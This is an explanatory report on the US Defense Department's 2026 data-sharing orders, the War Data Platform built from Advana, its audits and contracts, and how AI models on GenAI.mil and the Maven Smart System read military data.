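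### Should the holder have to justify a refusal?

The main argument for Hegseth's reversal is that officials have little incentive to share data. An official who shares a database gains little if the resulting tool works well, but may be blamed if the data leaks or someone misreads it. Refusing has almost no downside for the official, because the consequences fall on other people. The Defense Innovation Board found an "institutional bias toward systems security and data hoarding" and called for a culture in which components feel responsible for providing data. It also judged the department's classification guidance to be broken, with some of it missing and some full of errors. When the guidance doesn't settle a question, a careful official is likely to refuse.

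One of the board's anonymous contributors, a service member who worked with an innovation team, said that airmen would bring in ideas for apps, some already coded, and cybersecurity staff would ask what would happen if the Russians got into the database. The team eventually stopped encouraging such projects. But the contributor said the problem was often "not the person, but the rules the person follows". If so, the Barrier Removal Board is a better remedy than threatening people with dismissal.

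The board quoted "frustrated users" but did not set out the reasons data holders gave them, so readers cannot tell how many of the refusals were justified. Several of the problems it found did not involve refusals. A naval architect complained that most ship-model test data from before the 1990s exists only as paper reports and printed graphs in repositories that people cannot get into. Setting a deadline for data holders to justify denials will not get those records digitized.

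Opponents of the reversal can argue that data holders understand their data better than the CDAO does. The service in the hypothetical case runs the fleet, so it understands what five years of engine readings reveal. The CDAO, which may handle requests for thousands of databases, would probably see only a table of temperatures. Holders also know where their data is wrong, for example that one base recorded its readings in different units until 2022. Forcing a release does not transfer that knowledge, and a model built without it could make bad predictions that look convincing.

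Seven days may be too short to explain such problems. The service might need engineers to work out what the combined records show, security staff to assess the damage and lawyers to check the contracts. It would also have to consult any other agency that supplied some of the data. But the deadline is for giving reasons, not for handing over the data, so the service could tell Michael on the seventh day that its review was unfinished. Michael would have to decide whether to accept that, since the memo has no provision for extensions.

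The CDAO's record with the data it already holds is the most concrete argument against giving it more power. In an audit dated 7 May 2026, the DoW Inspector General (2026) examined the office's controls on Advana, which the Pentagon is turning into the War Data Platform. The office had given 26 of 29 privileged users, who have wider powers over the system than ordinary users, access without accurate and complete request forms. It also had no effective process for monitoring who used Advana, did not check that data arriving from other systems was complete, and did not tell the owners of those systems when a transfer went wrong. Officials blamed high staff turnover and shortages, and said they had not thought the relevant federal security standard applied to all the source systems.

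The audit undermines the assumption that data is secure once the CDAO has it, though it does not show that anyone misused data and does not cover releases under the January order. A service could reasonably cite the audit in a justification to Michael, who would then have to judge the security of an office that reports to him.

Making holders explain their refusals makes sense for ordinary records such as parts orders and maintenance logs, where release does little harm and many refusals come from habit. The case is much weaker for large collections that become sensitive only in combination. A better rule would give holders more time for those collections, or let an official outside Michael's organization review them.

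### Results so far

The department does not appear to have published how many components delivered catalogs by 8 February, how many requests they refused, how many disputes reached Feinberg or what the Barrier Removal Board has waived. No one is publicly known to have lost a job or funding for hoarding data.

The best opportunity to report results was a hearing of the House subcommittee on cyber and innovation on 14 May 2026, four months after the order. Stanley (2026) described the AI strategy in detail in *Written Statement for the Record of Mr. Cameron Stanley* but did not mention catalogs, denials or waivers. According to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*, none of the opening statements mentioned them either, though the senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, said he hoped to learn how Michael was using his "wide-ranging authorities".

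Stanley named some data that had become easier to use. During Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in early 2026, the War Data Platform team set up two-way sharing with GATES, which tracks military air cargo and passengers, and TRAC2ES, which tracks patient evacuations. Neither the memo nor the speech mentions medical data, so the inclusion of TRAC2ES is notable. The Maven team added new sources of signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and met the campaign command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours.

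These examples show that data moved quickly during a war, but not that the January order was the reason. Commanders in a major campaign can usually get data they could not get in peacetime. Stanley did not say whether any data owner had first refused, or whether the CDAO had to direct a release. He credited the two intelligence projects, Open Arsenal and Project Grant, with breaking down barriers between Title 10 and Title 50 data, but gave no example of a database they had opened.

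There are some signs that the listing is unfinished. In April, more than two months after the deadline, the Air Force was still describing a catalog it planned to build, and the Marine Corps did not issue its directive creating data stewards until December. Both services may have sent the CDAO partial lists in February, as the memo allows.

The missing figures on refusals and mistaken releases may not exist even inside the department. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast the pace-setting projects deploy AI, and told the CDAO to measure how much people use it. The public text contains no requirement to count either refusals or mistaken releases.

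## Where the data is brought together

A database that a component has listed and released is still of limited use if nobody can combine it with others. The Pentagon's main tool for combining data is the War Data Platform, which officials began building from Advana in January 2026. Most of the public evidence on the platform so far concerns accounting, and much less covers how it handles operational or intelligence data.

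### What a data integration layer does

The platform is built around a data integration layer, software that sits between the systems that record data and the applications that use it. Suppose a planner wants to know how many trucks at a base could leave tomorrow. One system records repairs, another records fuel and a third lists qualified drivers. The repair system identifies each truck by its serial number, while the fuel system uses the number painted on the truck's bumper.

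The layer first takes in a feed from each system, continuously or at set times. It converts the feeds to common formats, so that dates match and both numbers refer to the same truck. Next it attaches access rules, such as allowing only personnel staff to see drivers' medical restrictions. Finally, it offers the result to applications through a standard interface. A dashboard, a planning program and an AI model can then use the data without separate connections to the three systems.

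For AI, the conversion matters most, because a language model may count the same truck twice if nobody has matched the two numbering schemes. The wrong answer will be worded as confidently as a correct one.

In May 2025, Advana held about 65.7 petabytes (65.7 million gigabytes) of data from 437 systems in at least 55 components and federal organizations, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). The official who answered the auditors for the CDAO said Advana had more than 2,000 categories of data, each with stewards who control access to it.

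### Copying data or linking it

Advana stores copies of the records that source systems send it. In a linked, or federated, arrangement, the records stay in the source systems. When someone asks a question, a linking layer sends a query to each system and combines the results.

Copying data into one place makes large analyses easier because the records are in one format and a slow source system does not delay the answer. But a copy goes out of date between updates, and it gives the department a second set of records to protect, all of which an intruder could reach at once. Linking to the source systems keeps the data current and lets its owner control access. But it requires every source to have a working interface, and the Defense Innovation Board found that many systems near the front line lacked one. A query that draws on 40 systems may also fail because one is offline.

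The federated catalogs in Hegseth's data order suggest linking, but officials often describe the War Data Platform in terms closer to copying. At an Amazon Web Services conference in June, Stanley spoke of a "single repository of truth", according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026). Officials clearly do copy financial data. For operational data, Stanley said only that his office could quickly connect new feeds and expose them to applications, which could mean linking or copying. A mixture is likely, because live drone video and a payroll ledger have very different requirements.

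The CDAO uses data-sharing agreements to record the terms on which owners let data leave their systems, including restrictions on use and who must fix errors. The DoW Office of Inspector General found that 78 of Advana's 387 non-financial source systems had no agreement. Another system, the Global Decision Support System, had connected to Advana in November 2021 but had no agreement until October 2024, during the audit.

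The official answering for the CDAO rejected a recommendation to write the missing agreements immediately. The office planned instead to spend two years reducing the number of systems that need one, and to keep agreements for unusual cases. The plan has some logic, since negotiating hundreds of separate agreements is slow and the Data Decrees already make sharing the default. But an owner without an agreement has little basis for objecting if the platform later uses the data in an unexpected way. The auditors considered the recommendation unresolved, along with nine of their other 11.

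### From Advana to the War Data Platform

Advana, short for "advancing analytics", began in the office of the comptroller, the Pentagon's chief financial officer, after Congress passed a law in December 2017 requiring a shared repository for business data. According to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025), it had about 20,000 users within months of a 2021 launch and more than 72,000 by 2023. Its uses also expanded beyond accounting, and US troops used it with European partners to track munitions and other supplies going to Ukraine. Booz Allen Hamilton had a five-year contract to expand it, worth $674 million according to Defense One and $647 million according to DefenseScoop.

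The system could not keep up with this growth. In June 2024 the CDAO paused development to strengthen the underlying architecture. Its leaders also decided to split Advana into one part for the urgent and often classified needs of combat units and another for business records. They planned a ten-year contracting program worth up to $15 billion to bring in more companies.

The Trump administration then cut staff and consulting contracts, and in July 2025 the Pentagon put the $15 billion program on hold. One defense official told Defense One that Advana's contracted staff had fallen by 80 percent and that turnover was close to 60 percent. Other officials said that data was going back into separate "silos" and that, in isolated cases, people had returned to phone calls and emails to get it. The Pentagon called claims of dysfunction unfounded, and a person familiar with the contracts attributed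 the reductions to normal transitions. CDAO officials blamed turnover and staff shortages for some of the later audit's findings, which supports the critics on staffing.

The second memo of 9 January, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), revived the idea of splitting Advana. The memo is on the Deputy Secretary's letterhead, and DefenseScoop's *Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report* names Feinberg as its author, although some reports, including MeriTalk's and Edwards's *Accenture Federal Services Wins $821M CDAO Task Order for War Data Platform* (2026), attribute it to Hegseth. The CDAO must therefore report its progress to Feinberg, who also makes the final decision in disputes over access to data.

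Feinberg divided Advana among three teams. The War Data Platform team expands the integration layer and gives AI agents and other applications standardized access to data. Advana for Financial Management supports the audit. The WDP Application Services team sorts through the remaining applications, moves them to the new platform and helps components connect their own.

| Deadline | What the memo requires |
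|---|---|
| 8 February 2026 | The CDAO moves more Advana staff to the financial team and gives the comptroller a separate workspace; the comptroller names a program manager |
| 10 March 2026 | The CDAO submits a plan for expanding the integration layer and, with the comptroller, reviews every existing application |
| 9 May 2026 | The CDAO formally documents the requirements for the War Data Platform |
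| Every 45 days until the platform and the financial program are fully operational | The CDAO reports to Feinberg |
| Within 270 days after that | The CDAO recommends whether to make them programs of record |

Feinberg set no date for full operation, so it could be delayed indefinitely. Stanley said in June that the platform would become a program of record "pretty soon", which would give it a more dependable place in the budget.

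The memo presents the platform as a foundation for warfighting and intelligence, but its most specific instructions concern the audit. The financial team gets the first transfer of Advana staff and help from new recruits hired through a federal technology program. Feinberg also promised the comptroller as much independence on the platform as a military service has.

The division between the teams has since become harder to follow. In May, Stanley told Congress that the older Advana environment would continue to support finance and the audit, while the War Data Platform served warfighting and intelligence. By November the comptroller, Jules Hurst, was describing the War Data Platform as where his staff bring together data for the audit. This is consistent with the memo, under which the financial team is to use the platform. But when officials report progress on "the War Data Platform", they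 may mean the accounting work, the military work or both.

### The Accenture contract and its critics

The main contractor is Accenture Federal Services, the consulting company's US government arm. On 25 June 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, awarded it the integration work on the CDAO's behalf, over four other bidders. The task order is worth up to $821,270,264 over five years, but only the first year is certain, and the government can decide each year whether to extend it. DefenseScoop's *Post-Advana rebrand, Accenture selected for $821M War Data Platform integration deal* revealed the award on 9 July, about two weeks before the department announced it.

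Accenture has to connect data sources, keep the platform secure and run its help desk. DefenseScoop reported in August that the platform drew on more than 700 data sources. The audit counted 437 systems, but one system can supply several sources, so the two figures don't prove that the platform has grown. A Pentagon official told the outlet that the next steps were to upgrade the integration layer, build secure paths between networks and install more of the platform on classified networks. The parts that matter most for intelligence and combat data were therefore still unfinished seven months after the memo.

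The same article reported criticism of the award, most of it from an unnamed former senior defense official, who said the Pentagon had chosen "the same type of firm" that was behind Advana's problems, and many of the same people. At least two former CDAO officials now work for Accenture Federal Services. The former defense official also argued that the contract did too little to bring in the best commercial AI and conflicted with an executive order favoring fixed prices and payment for results.

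HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, lists the order as "cost plus award fee", which means the government covers the company's allowable costs and adds a fee that depends on performance. The government therefore bears most of the risk of overruns. The Pentagon replied that the first year uses a mix of pricing methods and that it would move to fixed prices as the requirements settled. This sequence is reasonable, because a company can hardly quote a fixed price for connecting hundreds of databases before anyone knows what state they are in. But it leaves the government exposed to overruns in the first year, when the uncertainty is greatest.

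Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed that the Pentagon needs the platform, but asked why earlier contracts worth "billions" had not already produced an integrated set of data for military planning. The contracts in the article do not add up to billions, since Booz Allen's was worth $647 million and the Pentagon canceled the $15 billion program before awarding it. His question is still fair, because Accenture faces many of the old systems and inconsistent labels that earlier contractors faced.

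The critics objected to the choice of contractor and the incentives in the contract, and they relied heavily on someone whose connection to the program is unknown. They did not show that the new platform had failed or mishandled data. The Pentagon said the initial order would produce measurable results within six months. If that period began with the award, the results are due in late December 2026.

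### The audit as a test

The financial audit is the best-documented test of whether the Pentagon can combine data from many systems and rely on the result. *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the department has about 149 financial management systems, including technology built on 50-year-old code. Hurst no longer plans to repair them all before the 2028 deadline for a clean audit. His staff instead take data out of the old systems and assemble it on the platform, he told Vincent (2026) in *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*.

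Databricks, a commercial data-management program, takes in regular feeds from 70 critical systems that account for most of the department's financial data. Staff then use Palantir's Foundry software to reconcile the transactions. For example, if the Navy buys an engine, the purchasing system, the payment system and the general ledger should all show the same amount. Foundry can flag the purchase if the amounts differ. A Reuters report in The Straits Times gives the number of core systems as 61 and says the department uses AI tools from Palantir and xAI to automate some of the reconciliation.

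The department as a whole failed its audit in November 2026, for the ninth year in a row. However, 14 of its 25 reporting entities passed, up from 11 the year before. These entities hold 56% of its assets, and it was the first time that clean opinions, meaning auditors' findings that financial statements are fairly presented, had covered a majority. That share is partly a forecast, because it includes opinions the department expects only in January and February 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026). Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, calculated that more than $2 trillion of the department's $4.8 trillion in assets still had no clean audit, according to Raw Story's *Hegseth's Pentagon 'can't show receipts' for trillions in assets in failed audit* (2026).

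It is unclear how much of the progress came from the platform. According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, the Marine Corps has received a clean audit opinion every year since fiscal 2023, well before the January memo. The Pentagon has also sent more than 300 contract auditors to check warehouse inventories around the world. Hurst credited them with closing gaps between the F-35 equipment in the field and the equipment in the records. Software can show that two databases disagree, but finding out which is right may require a physical check.

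There is better evidence on the platform's financial controls. Outside examiners gave Advana an adverse opinion on those controls in fiscal 2025, a senior official confirmed to DefenseScoop. The Department of War later announced a clean opinion for the period from 17 November 2025 to 30 June 2026, meaning the examiners found the controls well designed and effective. But the examination covered only controls over financial reporting, and the platform is hosted at impact level 5, below the level for classified data.

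The inspector general's audit covered Advana's 387 nonfinancial systems. The CDAO checked whether data arriving from financial systems was valid but left checks on nonfinancial data to the systems' owners and users. Much of the auditors' evidence dates from before the January memo, so some controls may have improved since. The auditors also found that senior leaders' staff could offer only limited examples of those leaders routinely using the data, which raises doubts about how much they relied on it.

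Success with financial data may not carry over to operations or intelligence. A payment can be checked against an invoice, and an entry in one account against its counterpart in another, but a radar track or an informant's report has no built-in check of this kind. The platform could copy a track perfectly and still show a commander the wrong ship, or the right ship where it was 20 minutes earlier. The 56% is a share of assets by value, so it does not measure how much of the department's data is accurate or on the platform. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency expect improved audit opinions in February, but these cover their accounts, not the quality of their intelligence.

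The main public evidence on operational data is Stanley's own account of the Iran campaign, in which he says the platform took in dozens of new feeds in real time. He gives no error rates and does not say how his staff checked the feeds.

Even a clean audit in 2028 could leave many of the original systems unreliable. In the fiscal 2025 audit, the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) counted 26 material weaknesses, which are serious flaws that raise the risk of undetected errors. Hurst says he still wants to fix such weaknesses over the long term but will not use them as a main measure of progress before 2028. Correcting the data after it leaves the source may be enough for accounting, but an AI tool that reads the source system directly would still get the errors.

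### The services' own platforms

The services also combine data themselves. The Army's main platform is Vantage, which uses Palantir software, while the Navy built its platform, Jupiter, inside Advana. The Air Force is planning its own catalog, and the Marine Corps has two shared platforms. A record may therefore pass through a service's own system before it reaches the War Data Platform. If the two systems use different labels or access rules, someone has to reconcile the differences.

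The Army found that many of its units could not access existing data. In April 2026 it set up the Army Data Operations Center, a small task force that takes requests for help from units around the world. Harper (2026), in *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*, reports that a unit opens a ticket when it needs data from another network or behind another security boundary, and the center arranges the connection. AI agents handle some of the forms and routine steps. Colonel Reginald Evans, who directs the center, said it will remove boundaries that keep soldiers from data.

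The center's deputy, Chad Nash, said problems that once took perhaps two months to solve now take days. He gave no totals, and the first requests may have been slow because the staff were still working out a process. The Army has extended the pilot to 1 October 2027, partly because the center still depends on borrowed personnel and needs time to create permanent posts.

The center's work suggests that even with a central platform, people will still be needed to arrange access case by case. The Army's chief data and analytics officer made a related point in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration*, saying that speed depends less on having the best algorithm than on how easily staff can fit AI agents into their work. The center may also come to consider security concerns, but Evans's description of its job gives it little scope to decide that a boundary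 should stay.

### Exchanges across agencies

The War Data Platform and the services' systems all belong to the Defense Department. President Trump ordered wider sharing in NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Section 4(f) told the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Energy and the director of the NSA to "initiate joint AI data and model exchanges" within 120 days, or by 3 October 2026. The exchanges must be accessible from multiple "enclaves" (separately protected parts of the government's networks) and serve missions the agencies share.

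The memorandum does not explain how an exchange would work. In a data exchange, the NGA might offer labeled satellite images of missile launchers to every agency that needs to recognize them. In a model exchange, it could train a model on those images and share the model. The other agencies would then not need to repeat the training or handle the images. But some of the images' content might remain in the model's weights, so the agencies would still have to decide who may use the model.

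The exchanges could include data that Hegseth has no power to open, because the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Energy can bring in the CIA and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories. However, the memorandum limits the exchanges to what is "consistent with applicable authorities", so an agency could still cite a legal restriction on particular data.

The October deadline has passed, but the order alone does not show that any exchange is operating. The four officials could arguably satisfy the word "initiate" by signing a plan or starting a small pilot, and Section 4(f) does not require them to publish anything when they do.

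## How AI models read the data in daily use

Once a component has released data, a language model can get it in three ways. A user can paste or upload it, a search system can retrieve it, or an agent can query the database that holds it. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI site, models appear to work mostly with documents that users supply. Operational and intelligence data reaches models mainly through the Maven Smart System.

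### From a file to an answer

Suppose an officer at a naval base wants to know which of its generators are overdue for an overhaul. In the simplest case, the officer already has the maintenance report and uploads it with the question.

The database applied its access rules earlier, when the officer opened the report. The AI site can confirm that the officer is an authorized user, but it usually can't determine whether this document is allowed there. It may scan for classification markings, but the scan won't catch a sensitive report that nobody marked, so in practice the officer decides. A log of the exchange would normally include the officer's name, the time, the file, the question and the answer.

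GenAI.mil also keeps "persistent chat histories", according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Users can return to earlier work, but if the base later restricts the report, the copy in the chat history does not change automatically.

With retrieval, the officer doesn't need to have the report. Software splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them in advance. When the officer asks a question, it finds the closest passages, compares their labels with the officer's permissions, and gives the model only the permitted ones. If the software checked only the finished answer, the model might already have mixed in facts from a forbidden passage. The index also needs current permissions, because an officer who changes jobs can keep reading files from the old job until the next update. A good log lists the passages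 the model received, so that an investigator can see where an answer came from.

An agent writes its own query to the maintenance database, sends it through an API and reads the result. It might then query a second database for spare parts and draft an order to the depot. Each database checks the account the agent logs in with. If that is the officer's account, the officer's usual access limits apply. Engineers may find it easier to give the agent its own account with wide access, but then the databases can't check whether the officer behind the request is entitled to the records, so the agent's software has to. Each database logs only its own queries, so reconstructing the whole task means matching several logs with the agent's record of its steps.

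Logs protect data only if someone examines them, and the inspector general found that the CDAO had no effective process for monitoring who used Advana. The Pentagon does not appear to have published which accounts its agents use, what its AI sites log or how long they keep the records. A former defense official involved in testing models for GenAI.mil told Nextgov, for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), that the preparation includes tracking users and their "unique security conditions". That suggests the site can treat users differently, but it doesn't show how precisely the site controls what each user may read.

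### GenAI.mil and its users

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first model (CDAO, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Contractors can also use it. Users may upload controlled unclassified information, such as a draft contract or a repair schedule, but not a Secret report, even if they have a clearance.

The clearest public example of retrieval on GenAI.mil is GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents. In June 2026 the CDAO (2026) announced that it was moving the tool there from the War Data Platform. Users were to get a test version on 26 June, and the CDAO expected the full version later in the summer. Stanley said the tool was moving because all employees could use GenAI.mil. That broad access makes GAMECHANGER useful but a poor test of access control, since it has little reason to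 limit what each reader sees by need to know.

GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by 2 July, more than half of the department's roughly three million personnel, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. But the figure appears to count everyone who has used the site at least once, and many have used it lightly. In May, when the site had 1.3 million users, CDO Magazine reported a little over 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user since the launch, or roughly two a week.

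A smaller group uses the site much more often. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, estimated in September that about half a million people use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

Other published figures are harder to reconcile. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes June's 1.5 million as daily users, which is three times Mazol's later daily estimate and probably a misreading. DefenseScoop (2026) gave the same number for personnel using the platform, without specifying daily use. Mazol put the total at 1.7 million on 22 September, but two days later *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure for a single week. Mazol may have been repeating the number from July.

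High usage is also weak evidence that the site is useful, because leaders have pushed people to use it. At the launch, a pop-up on government computers read "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that colleagues who saw it wondered whether someone had hacked their machines.

### Grok and ChatGPT arrive

Hegseth said at Starbase on 12 January that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would go live in the department later that month. It reached GenAI.mil seven months late, on 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

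In February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described ChatGPT as joining Gemini and Grok on the platform. But Nextgov reported just before the August launch that the Pentagon had not announced any deployment of xAI's model since signing an agreement for it in December. The February article probably described a planned deployment as if it had already happened.

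The reasons for ChatGPT's delay are better documented publicly than those for Grok's. Work on a version for controlled information began in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected it in early July. The department wanted an environment separate from the commercial product. DISA builds that environment, and the NSA looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. The former official who spoke to Nextgov called the process "arduous".

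Six months of preparation is far longer than Hegseth's target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. Later versions should take less time because they can reuse the same environment, but testing would still have to be much faster.

The new products also store and organize material for their users. ChatGPT Mil offers chat, files, projects and "custom GPTs" (versions of the chatbot set up for a particular task), according to the War Department's *Department of War Launches OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil*. Grok for Government adds workspaces and reusable "playbooks", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The War Department promises more ChatGPT features over time, but its announcement lists no connection to the department's databases.

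### Can users build agents?

An official with access to GenAI.mil complained in September that it had no API access and could not work inside an email inbox, and said "I can't build agents" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official pays for a commercial AI subscription at home and claimed to do there in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. A photograph in the same article shows the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents.

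Plenty of other evidence shows that people build agents on the site. Harper cites a senior official's count of 100,000 earlier in the year, and on 1 May the Department of War put the number at "hundreds of thousands". The two sides may mean different things by "agent". An official total can include a saved set of instructions and reference documents that helps staff fill out travel forms. The official seems to have wanted software that could read email, query databases and carry out a task across several programs, which is hard to build without an API. The official's account may also have lacked features that others had.

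The Pentagon has not published how many of its agents can query live records. That number matters more for the data order than the total number of agents, because an agent that reads only the documents its builder uploaded gives a model no new access to a database.

The evidence of benefit is thin. The Department of War claims that users have cut "many tasks from months to days", but its announcement does not identify the tasks or explain how the department measured the time saved. Another official told Vincent that the tool was imperfect but worth using wherever possible, and now refuses to see staff who have not run their work through AI at least once. The rule is partly meant to make staff learn, so it raises usage whether or not it improves the work. The official with the home subscription gave only a personal estimate, but the explanation is convincing because office workers spend much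 of their time moving information between programs.

### Commercial models on classified networks

On the morning of 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements on classified networks with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had acquired xAI) and Reflection, a startup that develops open-source models. Breaking Defense reported that Oracle joined hours later. Not all eight mainly develop models, and Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies. A Pentagon spokesperson said that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling details.

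The agreements cover impact levels 6 and 7, but journalists disagreed about what level 7 means. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, wrote that neither level goes above Secret. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) associated level 7 with "highly restricted data". The second account is more plausible, since a separate level would make little sense if level 6 already covered everything.

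The agreements did not bring general access straight away. In September Mazol still said the department was going to extend frontier models to the Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programs. Yet some of the new models were already handling classified work. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of this work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that all work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved months before. Both accounts can be true if the models were running inside particular programs while most people on the Secret network still had no general chatbot there.

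Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company on the classified networks, but the Pentagon dropped it after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. Michael expected to finish the move away from Anthropic by the end of September. He did not say whether his 90% figure referred to systems, users or volume of work, or whether it included the intelligence agencies. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA was using an Anthropic model despite the ban.

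The Pentagon could replace Maven's AI model without moving the data, because the records are stored in the platform and not in the model's weights. The new model still had to pass security checks, and its answers could differ from the old model's even when it read the same records. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both. He gave no test results, and he was not a neutral judge because the department was fighting Anthropic in court.

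### Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to have software search drone video for objects of interest. Stanley, who once led it, recalled that people watching screens for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, is a shared map and set of planning tools built on Palantir's software. It combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces.

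The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In 2024, Central Command's version of Maven, used by the command that runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

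In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a computer-vision model, which recognizes objects in images, scans a live feed and marks a possible target with a yellow box. A person checks the label and moves the target into a planning sequence with a few clicks. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

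Language models in Maven can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models, so they do not need to process the video themselves. Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe a tool called Maven Threads, which analyzes files that users upload, and another called Maven Agent Studio, which gives AI assistants access to an organization's information and tools. A third lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code. CSIS relied partly on company documents and demonstrations, including a 2023 demonstration of features that Palantir had only planned at the time. These sources are better evidence of what the product can do than of how units use it each day.

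Maven's users include the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, parts of the intelligence agencies and NATO allies. Mazol said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, as the war with Iran increased demand (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

The Marine Corps widened access to Maven again on 1 October. Its official message lets personnel in the listed commands get accounts only "within those domains they have authorized access", so a Marine without a Top Secret clearance cannot get an account on the Top Secret network. This is narrower than the "unfettered access" to the unclassified, Secret and Top Secret versions that an unnamed source described in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). The message does not cover how Maven separates users within a single network,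 where need to know would apply.

In a memo of 9 March, Feinberg also moved responsibility for approving Maven's security from the NGA to Michael's research and engineering office. That office now both promotes the system and decides whether it is secure enough to operate.

Stanley said in March that Maven had brought together what decision-makers used to follow on "eight or nine systems". By September his count was "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). There appears to be no public list of these systems. One named example is the Army's Command Post Computing Environment, which is software for headquarters staff. Maven is designed to automate the software's tasks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. In many cases, "replaced" probably means that staff no longer have to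 look at an older system's screen, but its sensors and databases still supply Maven.

Maven is also expanding beyond intelligence and targeting. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting among the uses Stanley described. But two weeks later, Stanley admitted that the department was "not good at" connecting its supply data all the way back to procurement and early manufacturing. Maven evidently holds some logistics data, but officials cannot yet use it to trace a missile shortage at the front back to the factory that makes a missing part.

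### Faster targeting

The best evidence of Maven's benefits concerns speed. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the main targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. That comparison probably overstates the gain, since an exercise lacks some of the confusion of a war. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that before such tools his colleagues spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. His account supports Hegseth's view that scattered data is a real handicap.

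The wartime figures are harder to interpret. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. But the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and Iran's defenses. None of these sources reports how many of the software's detections were wrong or how many strikes hit the wrong target, so it is impossible to judge whether staff kept up with the checking as the pace rose.

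### How much of the data models can reach

Nobody outside the Pentagon can calculate how much of its opened data AI models can read, because it has not released the number of databases in its components' catalogs or a list of those with a working connection to a model.

Models can probably reach only a small share of unclassified data directly. In principle, GenAI.mil's models can read almost any unclassified document that a user is allowed to upload, but someone has to find the document first, which is the problem the catalogs are supposed to solve. With GAMECHANGER, the CDAO showed that it can move a whole collection to the site, but policy documents are among the easiest records to share. There is little public evidence that GenAI.mil's models can query the hundreds of other sources on the War Data Platform.

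Models reach much more operational and intelligence data through Maven, where at least one command already had well over 100 sources in 2024. A language model connected to the platform may still receive only a vision model's labels for a video, or the few files a user selects, rather than every record. The user's network and permissions further limit what it can read.

Agents could let models read much more of the data, because they can look for records that their users don't know about. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents, though this is a plan rather than a working team.

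Computing power also limits how much data the models can read. A model needs more of it to read more text, and an agent may call the model dozens of times to finish one task. Stanley said in September that the rush to put AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and he wants the department to use models no larger than each job requires. Computing power is scarcer for classified work, which needs secure data centers, and Mazol has asked Congress to fund government-owned ones. Until they exist, the CDAO may open databases faster than it can provide the computers for models to read them.

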